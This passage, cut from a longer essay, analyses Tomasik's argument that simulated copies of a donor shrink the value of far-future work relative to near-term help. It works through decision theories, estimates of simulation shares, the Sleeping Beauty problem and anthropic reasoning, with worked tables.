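|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^2 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0099 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 10^4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10^6 | 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 101 | 100 | 0.99 |
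| 10^30 | 10^26 | 1 | 1 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1 |

When there are few simulated Earths, a larger future favors the far-future intervention. Increasing N from 10^2 to 10^4 raises the ratio about fiftyfold. But increasing N from 10^6 to 10^30 raises it by only 1%, and the ratio never exceeds TD/F, however large N is.

Under CDT, a larger future raises the stakes, but the donor's chance of being on the real Earth falls about as fast, which is also what weakened Vassar's Napoleon argument. Under EDT and FDT, doubling the size of a large future doubles the value of far-future work and also roughly doubles the number of Earths on which near-term help succeeds.

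The simulated Earths can be treated as part of the far future, since that is when someone runs them. Near-term help reaches a share F of far-future experience, because a copy of the donor is there to provide it. Far-future work reaches all far-future experience, but at strength D and with weight T. The total amount of experience cancels out, so the comparison is between F and T × D. The argument for near-term help therefore needs the discount D, and Tomasik points out that without it, far-future work would clearly be more valuable in his framework.

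N drops out only if F stays the same as N grows. Suppose instead that our descendants run a fixed number of simulated Earths, K, however much computing power they have. Then NF = K, and L/S is NTD/(K + 1), which grows in proportion to N. A historian who needed only a million simulations of our century would not run more just because she had a larger computer. But a civilisation with more computing power might also have more historians.

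If there are no full-Earth simulations, F is 0 and the ratio is NTD. With the comment's values for T and D and N = 10^30, the ratio is 10^26, so far-future fanaticism is correct for anyone who is certain that F is 0. The same is roughly true if F is positive but no larger than 1/N, because there is then at most about one simulated Earth for each real one.

### The same ranking with different stakes

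The next table shows what happens when we add simulations to a future with an N of 10^30, using the comment's other figures:

| | S | L | L/S |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulations, any theory | 1 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Simulations, CDT | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Simulations, EDT or FDT | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1 |

A causal decision theorist who learns about the simulations concludes that far-future work is worth much less than she thought, because she almost certainly can't do any. An evidential or functional decision theorist concludes instead that near-term help is worth much more than she thought. In both cases, the ratio of far-future value to near-term value is divided by NF + 1.

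Each intervention is worth exactly NF + 1 times as much under EDT and FDT as under CDT, so all three theories rank the interventions the same way. Neal's version of Newcomb's problem had the same structure on a smaller scale, with two of "you" and a causal value about half the evidential one. So a donor who accepts the assumptions of this case can choose a charity without first settling the dispute between the theories.

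The stakes do matter if she is comparing a donation with something whose value doesn't grow with the number of copies. Suppose donating would spare 100 animals on each of 1,001 Earths, but she would have to miss a concert. She would miss it to spare 1,000 animals but not to spare 100, and she does not care whether her copies hear the music. She goes to the concert under CDT but donates under EDT or FDT, because she then counts all 100,100 animals.

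When an agent is unsure how many copies she has, the possibilities with more copies contribute more to the expected value of near-term help under EDT and FDT, but not under CDT.

### The 2016 numbers

In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik replaces the comment's figures with estimates. He sets T at 10^4, because a small part of the future might contain extremely intense experiences, and D at 10^-3. He sets F at 10^-6 by guessing how much computing will go to simulations of our period. (The Center on Long-Term Risk's PDF version prints the heading for this last figure as a second value of T, which is a misprint.)

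The ratio is 10^4 × 10^-3 ÷ 10^-6, or 10^7. Far-future work is therefore about ten million times as valuable as near-term help.

To calculate S and L separately, we also assume that N is 10^30, which gives 10^24 simulated Earths for each real one. Under CDT, S is 1 and L is 10^7. Under EDT and FDT, S is 10^24 and L is 10^31. The ratio of L to S is therefore 10^7 under all three theories. Without simulations it would be 10^31, so the simulations reduce it by 24 orders of magnitude.

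The essay's ratio is ten million times the comment's because its T is 100 times larger, its D is 1,000 times larger, and its F is 100 times smaller, all of which raise the ratio. None of these differences is large compared with the uncertainty about the quantities themselves, so the factor of 10^7 is less decisive than it sounds.

With his values for T and D, however, no value of F would make near-term help better. T × D is 10, and F cannot be more than 1 because it is a share. Even if full-Earth simulations accounted for all far-future experience, the formula would still give a ratio of 10.

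But changing F that much would also change T, which is an average over all far-future experience. Simulated people on simulated Earths presumably feel about as intensely as we do, so if they accounted for nearly all future experience, T would be close to 1. With D still at 10^-3, the ratio would be about 10^-3, and near-term help would be 1,000 times better. F and T are nearly independent only when F is small. If F is 10^-6, near-term help is better when T × D is below 10^-6, for example if T is 1 and D is below 10^-6.

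### What the calculation assumes

The calculation counts only each intervention's intended effects. Tomasik's examples are replacing lawns with gravel, so that fewer insects live and suffer there, and spreading the idea that it is wrong to run detailed simulations of ecosystems. He assumes that the gravel has no effect on the far future and that spreading the idea has no effect on the near term, although he doesn't believe either assumption.

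The formula also adds up welfare impartially. A unit of experience counts equally on the real Earth and in a computer, and the thousandth identical unit adds as much as the first. Someone who thinks exact duplicates of an experience add little value would put S well below NF + 1 under EDT and FDT. T is the only unequal weight in the formula, and the later discussion of intensity covers it.

Another assumption is that simulations have no far future. Tomasik considers two long simulations, each a fifth as large as base reality. Donors in them would also influence the far future, which would add about 40% to L under EDT or FDT. A civilisation with enough computing for N units of experience cannot simulate more than N units of far future, so L could at most double unless aliens take an unusual interest in us. Tomasik guesses that simulated futures would amount to about a hundredth of the real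 one.

Long simulations matter more through their effect on F. Nearly all of a long simulation would depict the time after space colonisation, so it would add very little to F relative to the computing it used. If most simulations were long, we would have far fewer copies, and the far-future intervention's advantage would be much larger. We consider how likely this is next, when estimating F.

Perfect copies can be simulated at different levels of detail. A crude simulation might give everyone in it a third of the normal amount of sentience. Tomasik suggests counting your copy there as a third of a copy, because the beings it can help have only a third as much experience. But the calculation requires every copy to choose what you choose. The section on imperfect copies drops this requirement.

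Finally, the formula treats F as known. Tomasik acknowledges that he should have calculated the expected values of L and S separately, over all possible values of T, D and F, before dividing one by the other. He used single figures because inventing complete probability distributions is complicated, and he tried to set them nearer to the expected values than to the medians. The two can differ greatly, since a small chance of an extreme value can dominate an average. Uncertainty about F needs separate treatment, after the estimates of F, because F affects both the number of copies and how much the donor can achieve.

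## Estimating how many simulated copies there are

Nobody can observe F, so we have to estimate it by guessing what future civilisations will choose to compute. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik guesses 10^-6 but says the true share could be close to 100% or below 10^-15.

### How Tomasik reaches 10^-6

We can split F into three shares and multiply them together:

1. The share of far-future experience that occurs in ancestor simulations of any kind.
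2. The share of that experience set in our period, when a civilisation is almost ready to colonise space.
3. The share of the experience in simulations of our period that belongs to full-Earth simulations, which contain the beings that near-term help could reach.

Tomasik sets the first share at 10^-4 and the second at 1%, which gives a product of 10^-6. He makes the second share small because simulators may also want to study the origin of life, prehistory and the first years after a planet's "singularity", when machine intelligence transforms its civilisation.

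He thinks 10^-4 is probably too high as a best guess, but he chose it as an average. A 0.05% chance that posthumans devote 20% of all experience to ancestor simulations is enough to produce that average. In that case, F would be 20% of 1%, or 2 × 10^-3. In the other 99.95% of cases, F could be close to zero.

The third share does not appear in his calculation. F includes only full-Earth simulations by definition, so 10^-6 is right only if those simulations contain nearly all the experience in simulations of our period. This is plausible because small simulations contain so little experience. Simulators would have to run a party with 50 guests 140 million times to produce as much human experience as an equally long simulation of seven billion people. If small simulations nevertheless contained nine-tenths of the experience, F would fall to 10^-7.

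All three are shares of experience, not of computing. If ancestor simulations produce ten times as much experience per operation as other programs, they can account for 10^-4 of all experience while using only about 10^-5 of all computing. Anyone who starts by guessing their share of computing has to convert it to a share of experience.

### Would anyone want so many simulations of one period?

If N is 10^30, an F of 10^-6 means 10^24 simulated Earths for every real one. One can reasonably doubt that anyone would want so many.

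Suppose simulators had no special interest in our period and simulated each part of history in proportion to the experience it contained. Our period holds about 1/N of all experience, or 10^-30, so F would be only about 10^-30 even if all far-future experience took place in simulations. There would be roughly one simulated Earth for each real one, and L/S would be about half of N × T × D, which is still astronomically large. F would also shrink as the future grew, so L/S would keep rising with N. On this view, F should be far below 10^-6 because most of what there is to simulate lies in the far future. The case for near-term help would then depend on D being extremely small.

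Our own simulations give this view some support. Most of the characters people simulate today are in video games and bear little resemblance to anyone's ancestors. Game designers also prefer battles to office work. But we may be able to infer little about posthumans from this, just as a soldier in a strategy game could infer little about the people who programmed it. That is a reason to distrust every estimate of F, including very low ones.

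The assumption of proportional interest is also doubtful. A civilisation cannot simulate its entire future, so it has to choose which parts of history to simulate, and it may be especially interested in the years before space colonisation.

The number of simulations also seems less absurd when we compare it with the size of the future. An F of 10^-6 requires only one simulated Earth for every million Earths' worth of experience. We can easily imagine a society a million times the size of ours running one such simulation.

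The number of simulations depends largely on why the simulators run them. Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, points out that researchers need far more simulations than people who want entertainment. To find out what caused the First World War, researchers would have to run a very large number of simulations with different starting conditions and look for trends. But a million runs would be enough to estimate the probability of war to within about a tenth of a percentage point. A researcher with one question has little use for 10^24 runs, so research fits the earlier case in which simulators run a fixed number of Earths and F shrinks as the future grows. New questions would require more runs, but it is unclear whether the total would grow as fast as N.

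People who value ancestor simulations for their own sake would not run out of reasons to make more. Tomasik uses them to argue for a rough lower bound on F. He multiplies two quantities:

- the fraction of civilisations that value such simulations intrinsically, weighted by their computing power
- the fraction of their computing power that they spend on them

He guesses that the product is at least about 10^-15 or 10^-20. He reasons that at least one of the roughly 10^10 people alive today would probably value accurate ancestor simulations in this way. If that person controlled an equal share of humanity's future computing (10^-10) and used a hundred-thousandth of it for full-Earth simulations, F would be 10^-15.

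This is a guess, and F could be lower. People with unusual tastes may not control any of the future's computing power, and a civilisation that considers such simulations cruel could ban them. But bans would have to work almost everywhere to bring F close to 10^-30.

### Long simulations and unlimited computing power

F would also be tiny if simulators devoted nearly all their simulation resources to the time after space colonisation. Tomasik imagines two simulations of the far future in which planets like ours account for 10^-20 of the experience. If we ignore everything outside the simulations, F is 10^-20. But he says it would be unreasonable to be confident in so low a figure, because most simulations are probably short. He suggests that their lengths may follow a power law.

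This reply is incomplete, because F depends on how much experience the short simulations contain, not on how many there are. Suppose simulations range from one Earth's worth of experience to 10^20 times that, with computing use proportional to experience. Divide them into 20 bands, each covering a tenfold range. If each band has a tenth as many simulations as the band below it, every band uses about the same amount of computing, and the shortest simulations get about a twentieth of the total. If each band has a third as many as the one below, the shortest get only about 10^-10 of the total. Most simulations are short in both cases, but F differs by a factor of several hundred million.

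Long simulations might also contain short ones, if the people inside them run simulations of their own. These nested simulations have to become smaller at each level, because the computers in base reality have to run all of them. Tomasik quotes a calculation based on an estimate by Seth Lloyd of MIT that the particles of the real universe could process 10^92 bits of information. If every world ran a million simulations, the sixteenth level would contain 10^96 of them, or 10,000 for every available bit. Simulators would have to restrict the nesting, for example by ending simulations early.

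If computing power in base reality has no limit, simulators might run whole universes from the big bang until the stars die, and look at whichever part interested them. Tomasik suggests that even then, those who value simulations for their own sake might run millions of short ones for every long one. He adds that civilisations inside the long simulations would probably run simulations too. Most of our copies would then live in these nested simulations, and the outermost simulators would resemble deist gods who start a universe and leave it alone.

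The second answer seems right if the civilisations inside the long simulations have limited computing power. Each long simulation then takes the place of base reality in the formula, and F is the share of experience that its civilisations devote to simulating us. We still have to estimate that share, and unlimited computing power outside the simulation does not make it easier.

### Whether simulated people are conscious

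If simulated people have no experiences, a donor's copies cannot help anyone in a simulation. But that would also lower the value of far-future work, because most minds in a very large future would probably be digital.

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that digital minds are conscious, and that nearly all far-future minds are digital. Under EDT and FDT, the expected value of near-term help falls from NF + 1 to 0.1 × NF + 1, and that of far-future work falls from NTD to 0.1 × NTD. When NF is large, both fall by about a factor of ten, so the ratio between them barely changes. Tomasik similarly replies, without the arithmetic, that someone who does not care about simulated humans has less reason to care about the far future in general.

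The reductions do not cancel if the doubt applies only to ancestor simulations. Simulators might use shortcuts that imitate human behaviour without producing experience, while other digital minds in the same civilisation were conscious, and F would then be lower. Greene objects that a program that reliably behaves like a person would need nearly the same computational processes as a human mind, and that most philosophers of mind accept that such processes could produce mental states in something other than a brain. His argument is strongest for simulations that have to predict what people will do, and weaker for background characters whom nobody examines closely.

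### Simulations with one mind or a few

Tomasik notes that with the computing power needed to simulate all of humanity once, simulators could instead run about seven billion simulations in which you are the only mind. You might conclude that most of your copies are alone.

That doesn't follow, because simulators have no obvious reason to choose you. If they made one single-person simulation for each of seven billion people, there would be one copy of you, the same number as in a single simulation of the whole population. Famous people may be an exception. Tomasik says that the technology entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, who think they are probably simulated, may have better grounds for the belief than ordinary people do.

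Simulations of a few people in a small area could still be common. Tomasik wonders whether there are 5 or 20 simulations without animals for each one that includes them. This number does not directly affect the comparison between the two charities, because L/S stays the same under all three decision theories. Under EDT and FDT, a simulation without animals adds nothing to S or L, since neither charity does any good there. Under CDT, it reduces the donor's chance of being on the real Earth and her chance of being on any Earth with animals by the same factor. Small simulations lower F only if they use computing power that would otherwise have gone to full-Earth ones.

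Small simulations matter more when a donor compares helping distant strangers with helping a friend. If there are 20 small simulations for each full-Earth one, and the friend is in all of them, then helping the friend succeeds in 21 simulations, while helping a distant stranger succeeds only in the full-Earth one. Tomasik says this may be the first good justification for giving slightly more weight to people near oneself. He keeps the adjustment small because he doubts that most simulations leave out distant people.

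One reason for this doubt is that other people are hard to fake. A convincing simulation of you probably needs real minds for your friends, who need convincing friends of their own. Tomasik suspects that simulating everyone would be easier than hiding where a partial simulation ends. The same reasoning applies to the past, since your grandparents' memories depend on people they knew. He wonders whether the detail gradually decreases further back in time, so that in most simulations of our time Julius Caesar never existed in any substantial way.

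The number of simulated animals is harder to estimate. Simulators would probably need to model pets, farm animals and large wild animals in detail when someone is watching them, and including every animal would make ecosystems behave more realistically. But simulators might use crude models for plankton, or reuse stored results from earlier runs. Near-term work on insects or plankton may therefore succeed in fewer simulations than work on farm animals.

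Watching animals could do harm if it leads simulators to add detail. In Tomasik's example, monitoring a hectare of land allows people to reduce the suffering there by 10%. There is a 50% chance that the animals are already simulated in detail, so the expected benefit is 5% of the normal amount of suffering. There is also a 5% chance that monitoring causes simulators to replace crude animals with detailed ones, which would create 90% of the normal amount of suffering where there was none. The expected harm is therefore 4.5%, nearly as large as the benefit, though Tomasik does not know whether the figures are reasonable.

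### How likely it is that we are simulated

Philosophers have stated credences in the hypothesis that we live in a simulation, but not in particular values of F. In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Harris reports credences of about 20% for Bostrom and about 25% for David Chalmers. Greene puts Bostrom's odds at about 1:2, a probability of one third. The difference between the two figures for Bostrom is small compared with the uncertainty about F.

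We can learn little about F from these credences in any case, beyond whether it is well above 1/N. If N is 10^30, almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated whether F is 10^-6 or 10^-20, but L/S is 10^14 times higher in the second case.

Bostrom's three alternatives also affect the formula differently. If nearly all civilisations die out before they colonise space, N is small, and the far future matters less than its defenders think. If posthumans survive but have no interest in simulating their ancestors, N is large and F is close to zero, which is the best case for far-future work.

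Arguments that we are simulated rely on beliefs about computing power and history, which we form by observing the world around us. If that world is a simulation, we may be able to infer little from it about base reality, including how many people live there and how many simulations they run. So it is hard to see how anyone could learn that simulated people outnumber real ones.

Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, avoids the difficulty by asking only what we should expect if we are not simulated, since our evidence about the world is then generally reliable. He argues that the odds that we are simulated are at least as high as the ratio of simulated to real people we should expect in that case. *Erkenntnis* later published a peer-reviewed version (Thomas 2024).

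He illustrates the proof with two possibilities. If you are real, there is a 90% chance that no simulated people like you exist, and a 10% chance that there are 100 for every real one. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100, or 10. The odds then follow in three steps:

1. "You are real and there are no simulated people" is nine times as likely as "you are real and there are 100 for every real one".
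2. "You are simulated and there are 100 for every real one" is 100 times as likely as "you are real and there are 100 for every real one", since that is the ratio of simulated to real people in such a world.
3. The relative weights are therefore 9 and 1 for being real and 100 for being simulated, so the odds are 100 to 10, or 10 to 1.

Although simulations seemed unlikely at the start, the probability of being simulated is about 91%. This result treats 10% as your credence in a world with many simulations, given that you are real. If 10% is instead your credence before you consider whether you are real, your probability of being simulated is 0.1 × 100/101, or about 10%. Thomas's version is appropriate if our evidence about posthumans is about what would happen if the world were as it appears. This seems a fair description of evidence about technology and human motives.

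Tomasik's figures, an N of 10^30 and an expected F of 10^-6, give an expected ratio of 10^24, so by this argument the odds of being simulated are at least 10^24 to 1. The 99.95% chance that posthumans have little interest in ancestor simulations makes almost no difference.

The argument requires a reference class, a group of people whose situation captures nearly all our relevant evidence. Thomas chooses people who live on minor variants of 21st-century Earth. This leaves out the fact that our universe is vast and was mostly lifeless for billions of years. Simulators would probably fake the empty parts, so knowing that they are real would be strong evidence that we are not simulated. If we add this fact to the definition, few simulated people belong to the class and the expected ratio falls.

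One could answer that we know only how the universe appears, and it would appear vast and lifeless in a simulation too. Thomas prefers to think of evidence as facts about the world, but suggests that a person in our position may not be able to know that the emptiness is real. He admits he has no compelling argument for this, so critics who think we do know such things can resist his conclusion.

Thomas also rejects the common belief, shared by Bostrom and Greene, that running simulations ourselves would make it very likely that we are simulated. Thomas imagines people in base reality creating 100 simulated worlds, each of which contains 100 more. Of the 10,101 worlds, 10,000 contain no simulations, so discovering that your world does contain some is evidence that you are in or near base reality. Learning merely that your world *appears* to contain simulations makes it more likely that you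 are simulated only if such appearances are more common in simulations than in base reality, and Thomas sees no reason to think that they are.

Discovering how to run simulations could therefore raise our estimate of F without making us more confident that we are simulated. A donor who follows EDT or FDT needs to estimate only F, not the probability that we are simulated.

### Why simulators might hold back

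Greene argues that any civilisation that might itself be simulated risks destroying itself by starting to run ancestor simulations. If simulated people can run simulations, demand for computing power in base reality may grow without limit. The simplest remedy is to terminate any simulation whose inhabitants start running their own.

He illustrates the problem with Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program to simulate millions of variations of her past. To prevent nesting, the program terminates any simulation in which the simulated Margaret runs the program. Margaret can't tell whether she is real. Running the program is worth 1 if she is real and −1 if she is simulated, and not running it is worth 0.

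Under EDT, her choice to run the program is evidence that the real Margaret ran it too, and therefore that she herself is probably simulated. Running it has negative expected value, so she refrains. Under CDT, she should run it if she thinks there is less than a 50% chance that doing so would terminate her. But this chance rises and falls with her confidence that she will run it, so she faces the same instability as the traveller in Damascus.

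If Margaret expects to refrain for reasons that the real Margaret would share, she can infer that nobody has run the program and that she is real. Greene thinks similar reasoning may apply to us. Scientists would not normally run an experiment with even a 0.001% chance of destroying the world unless the rewards were extreme. If posthumans are equally careful, they will not build ancestor simulations, and F will be close to zero.

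Harris uses this to argue for Bostrom's second alternative. A civilisation has to worry about its own simulations and any that its simulated people may create. Any of these could need more computing power than is available, or alarm simulators further up who fear for their own safety. An obvious objection is that humans have been reckless about nuclear weapons and climate change. Harris replies that those are partly problems of collective action, in which each state gains by doing what is bad for all, whereas each would-be simulator has a selfish reason not to run simulations.

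This reply is less convincing if the technology becomes cheap. Greene concedes that individuals might eventually be able to run ancestor simulations on their own. In a world with a billion potential simulators, one person's restraint would do little to protect her, and the situation would resemble climate change after all. Greene answers that civilisations which survive long enough must have learned to control dangerous technologies, or they would already have destroyed themselves with other weapons.

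Even widespread caution would leave many copies. Suppose it cut the computing power used for full-Earth simulations to a millionth of what it would otherwise have been. F would fall from 10^-6 to 10^-12, but with an N of 10^30 there would still be 10^18 simulated Earths for each real one. Caution would have to reduce F to about 1/N to fully restore the astronomical advantage of far-future work.

### The L/S ratio for different values of F

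The table uses the formula L/S = TD/(1/N + F) with N = 10^30. The third column uses the essay's values for T and D, whose product is 10. The last column uses the values from Tomasik's earlier LessWrong comment, whose product is 10^-4.

| F | Simulated Earths per real one | L/S with T = 10^4, D = 10^-3 | L/S with T = 10^2, D = 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 10^28 | 10^3 | 10^-2 |
| 10^-4 | 10^26 | 10^5 | 1 |
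| 10^-6 | 10^24 | 10^7 | 10^2 |
| 10^-8 | 10^22 | 10^9 | 10^4 |
| 10^-10 | 10^20 | 10^11 | 10^6 |
| 10^-15 | 10^15 | 10^16 | 10^11 |
| 10^-20 | 10^10 | 10^21 | 10^16 |
| 0 | 0 | 10^31 | 10^26 |

Near-term help is better only in the first row of the last column. At Tomasik's lower bound of 10^-20, simulations still reduce the far future's advantage by a factor of ten billion, but far-future work remains much better with either pair of values for T and D.

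## Handling doubt about simulations without counting copies twice

A donor who knew F could rank the two interventions without choosing between CDT, EDT and FDT. But F is uncertain, and there may be no full-Earth simulations at all. Her ranking can then depend on her decision theory and on whether she treats her own existence as evidence that people like her are numerous. In an example below, far-future work is worth 10^26 times as much as near-term help, 100 times as much, or the same amount, depending on how she combines her decision theory with her treatment of that evidence.

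### Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers usually discuss this kind of evidence with the Sleeping Beauty problem, and Armstrong describes the standard version in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017). Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, then put her back to sleep. If the coin landed heads, they never wake her again. If it landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her on Tuesday. They never tell her what day it is. The problem is how confident Beauty should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

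"Halfers" answer one half because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so waking gives her no evidence about the coin. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) gives the same answer when the reference class is all her wakings. Under SSA, she keeps the original probability of each possible world and divides it equally among the wakings in that world. This gives one half to Monday after heads, and one quarter each to Monday and Tuesday after tails.

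"Thirders" answer one third, because she could be experiencing any of three wakings, all equally likely to occur, and only one of them follows heads. This answer follows from the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which a possible world gets more credence in proportion to the number of observers in it who could be you.

In the simulation version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, heads means that only the real Earth exists, and tails means that there is also one simulated Earth. A halfer who wakes up on what seems to be Earth doesn't change her credence that the simulated Earth exists, while a thirder raises hers.

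Armstrong turns the problem into a decision by offering Beauty a coupon at every waking that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose that all her money goes to a cause she cares about equally on both days. The most she will pay depends on her credences and her decision theory:

| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50p | 67p |
| SIA | 67p | 80p |

Under CDT she counts one purchase, and under EDT she counts both of the purchases she would make after tails.

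We can check these prices from Sunday's point of view. If Beauty always buys at a price of £x, she makes 2 × (1 − x) after tails and loses x after heads, for an average of 1 − 1.5x. Buying is profitable below about 67p. At 60p, a halfer who uses CDT turns down an average gain of 10p. At 75p, a thirder who uses EDT buys and loses 12.5p on average, because she counts the extra waking twice, once when she raises her credence in tails from one half to two thirds and again when she doubles what she wins after tails.

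Armstrong notes that an evidential decision theorist who uses the self-sampling assumption (SSA) generally makes the same decisions as a causal decision theorist who uses the self-indication assumption (SIA). So we cannot infer someone's credences from her choices unless we know her decision theory.

### A 1% chance of simulations

In an invented case for the donor, N is 10^30 and T × D is 10^-4. There is a 1% chance that F is 10^-4, which would mean 10^26 simulated Earths, and a 99% chance that F is 0. There is one real Earth either way, and all the donors are exact copies of one another. Far-future work done on the real Earth is worth N × T × D, or 10^26.

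Suppose first that the donor combines SSA with CDT and her reference class is everyone who seems to live on present-day Earth. Both possible worlds contain such people, so her credence in simulations stays at 1%. If there are no simulations, she is on the real Earth and far-future work is worth 10^26. If there are simulations, her chance of being on the real Earth is about 10^-26, so far-future work is worth about 1. The expected value of far-future work, L, is therefore 0.99 × 10^26 + 0.01 × 1, or about 10^26. The expected value of near-term help, S, is 1 because it works wherever she is.

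If she combines SIA with CDT, she multiplies each world's probability by its number of Earths. The world with simulations gets a weight of 0.01 × 10^26, or 10^24, and the world without them gets 0.99. She is now almost certain that simulations exist, and her chance of being on the real Earth is about 10^-24. L is 10^-24 × 10^26, or 100, and S is still 1.

Under EDT or FDT, she can use her prior credences, 1% that there are simulations and 99% that there are not, and add up what all the donors achieve. Far-future work is worth 10^26 in either case, since the real donor does it in both. Near-term help succeeds on about 10^26 Earths if there are simulations and on one if there are not, so its expected value, S, is 0.01 × 10^26 + 0.99 × 1, or about 10^24. The ratio of far-future to near-term value is again 100.

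Finally, suppose she combines SIA with EDT. She is almost certain that simulations exist, so she expects near-term help to succeed on about 10^26 Earths. L is also 10^26, so the ratio is 1.

| | Credence in simulations | L | S | L/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA with CDT | 1% | 10^26 | 1 | 10^26 |
| SIA with CDT | almost 100% | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| EDT or FDT with prior credences | 1% | 10^26 | 10^24 | 100 |
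| SIA with EDT | almost 100% | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1 |

The last donor makes the mistake that led Beauty to pay 80p. She uses the large number of copies twice, first to conclude that simulations almost certainly exist and then to multiply the value of near-term help. Her initial 1% probability therefore barely affects her answer, and a prior credence of one in a million would have given almost the same ratio. A functional decision theorist would make the same mistake if she used SIA credences.

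### The choice of reference class

The figure for SSA with CDT depends on a narrow reference class. Suppose the donor instead counts everyone who ever lives, including far-future beings who know that they are not on present-day Earth. For simplicity, treat each unit of experience as an observer, so that each world contains about 10^30 observers. The share who seem to live on present-day Earth is 10^-4 if there are simulations and 10^-30 if there are not, so finding herself among them multiplies the odds of simulations by 10^26.

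SIA multiplies the odds by the same factor. With the wide class, SSA therefore gives a ratio of about 100 under CDT and about 1 under EDT. Armstrong says that SSA's results generally resemble SIA's more closely as the reference class grows. He adds that the boundaries of a class can seem somewhat arbitrary.

When N is uncertain, a wide class can also favor near-term help even if there are no simulations. Suppose there are none, and humanity has a 50% chance of dying out soon and a 50% chance of a future with an N of 10^30. With the narrow class, L is half of 10^26. With the wide class, the donor would be extremely unlikely to be among the first people in so large a future, so her credence in that future falls to about 10^-30. L then falls to 10^-4, which makes near-term help 10,000 times better.

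This is a form of the Doomsday argument, which infers from our early position in history that humanity will probably not last long. A donor who wants to study the effect of simulations alone should leave this argument out of the calculation. She can do so by using the narrow class, which is also intuitively justified because it contains only people whose situation she cannot tell apart from her own in the relevant respects.

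### Averaging over possible worlds

We can now state a rule for any number of possible worlds. Let E[...] be an average over the worlds, weighted by prior credences, and suppose that each world has one real Earth. With the narrow reference class:

- SSA with CDT: **L/S = E[NTD/(NF + 1)]**
- Deciding for all copies: **L/S = E[NTD] / E[NF + 1]**

In the formula for SSA with CDT, the donor calculates a ratio for each world and then averages the ratios. When she decides for all copies, she averages the value of each intervention across worlds and then divides one average by the other. The two procedures give the same result if there is only one possible world, which is why the theories agreed when F was known.

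SIA with CDT gives the same result as deciding for all copies. The donor multiplies the weight of each world by NF + 1, but her chance of being on the real Earth in that world is 1/(NF + 1), so the two factors cancel in L. For SIA with EDT, the ratio is E[(NF + 1) × NTD] / E[(NF + 1)²], where the square counts the copies twice.

If N, T and D are known and only F is uncertain, deciding for all copies gives TD/(1/N + E[F]). Only the average value of F matters, which supports Tomasik's use of an average instead of a best guess. His ratio of 10^7 holds even if the whole average comes from a 0.05% chance that F is 2 × 10^-3.

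For SSA with CDT, the lowest values of F dominate instead. If F is 10^-20 in the other 99.95% of cases, the ratio is about 10^21, and if F is 0 in those cases, it is about 10^31. Tomasik's conclusion that simulations greatly reduce the far future's advantage therefore does not hold for a donor who combines SSA with CDT and is uncertain about F. She should look for evidence that F might be negligible, while a donor who decides for all copies should look for evidence that it might be large.

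When N is also uncertain, the comparison depends on the average of N × F. Suppose N is equally likely to be 10^30 or 10^40, and T × D is 10^-4. If F is 10^-4 in the smaller future and 0 in the larger one, the average of NTD is about 5 × 10^35 and the average number of Earths is about 5 × 10^25, so far-future work is 10^10 times better. If F is 0 in the smaller future and 10^-4 in the larger one, the interventions are equally good, even though the average value of F is the same as before. Deciding for all copies therefore rules out an enormous advantage for far-future work only if the largest possible futures also contain a substantial share of simulated Earths.

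These averages may not exist. Armstrong points out that SIA breaks down when the expected number of observers is infinite. His own theory still works in some of those cases, such as when there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be.

### The reply that we might be in base reality

In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik reports a defence of far-future fanaticism that resembles Vassar's comparison with Napoleon. According to this defence, any chance of being in base reality is a chance of having an astronomical effect, which near-term help supposedly could never have.

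A donor who combines SSA with CDT should accept this argument. In the case above, the world without simulations contributes almost all of her expected value. Even if she were 99% confident that there were 10^26 simulated Earths, the remaining 1% would make far-future work 10^24 times better.

Tomasik answers that the argument may work if you consider yourself to be only one of your copies, but that you are deciding for all of them, so near-term help does have an astronomical expected effect. He separates two cases, one in which F is about 1/N or smaller and one in which it is much larger. If L is about the same in both, the overall ratio is at most about the ratio for the larger F, divided by the probability that F is that large. In our example, that is 1 divided by 0.01, or 100. He concludes that his argument needs only a modest probability of simulations, such as 1% or 0.01%.

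His algebra is correct for a donor who decides for all copies, because L is then the same with and without simulations. It would fail for SSA with CDT, where L falls from 10^26 to about 1 once there are simulations. Dividing by the probability also matters more than he implies. A probability of 1% raises the ratio by a factor of 100, and 0.01% raises it by a factor of 10,000. This hardly matters next to 10^26, but it could easily change the answer when the two interventions are close in value.

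He also slightly overstates the strength of the argument for base reality. A donor who thinks of herself as a single copy can still reject it if she uses SIA, because her chance of being in a world without simulations is then only about 10^-24. The argument requires SSA, a narrow reference class and CDT together.

The same calculation can be used to answer Vallinder, who gave each of Bostrom's alternatives a credence of one third. Suppose N is 0 if civilisations die out early, F is 0 if posthumans run no simulations, and the other figures are as before. For a donor who decides for all copies, L is two thirds of 10^26 and S is about one third of 10^26, so the ratio of L to S is about 2.

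Deciding for all copies is also uncomfortable, because a small chance of simulations can determine the choice. If we lower T × D to 10^-7 in the example with a 1% chance of simulations, L is 10^23 and S is 10^24, so near-term help is ten times better. Yet there is a 99% chance that no simulations exist, in which case far-future work is 10^23 times better. Someone who distrusts far-future fanaticism because it depends on improbable outcomes with enormous stakes should be wary of this result too, although 1% is a much larger probability than such fanaticism usually relies on.

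### Betting losses

One argument against combining SSA with CDT is that a person who does so can accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that she considers fair but that together guarantee her a loss. In the next table, which uses invented stakes, Beauty accepts one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes.

| | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer using CDT: Sunday | −£15 | +£15 |
| Halfer using CDT: each waking | +£10 | −£10, twice |
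| Total | −£5 | −£5 |
| Thirder using EDT: Sunday | +£15 | −£15 |
| Thirder using EDT: each waking | −£20 | +£5, twice |
| Total | −£5 | −£5 |

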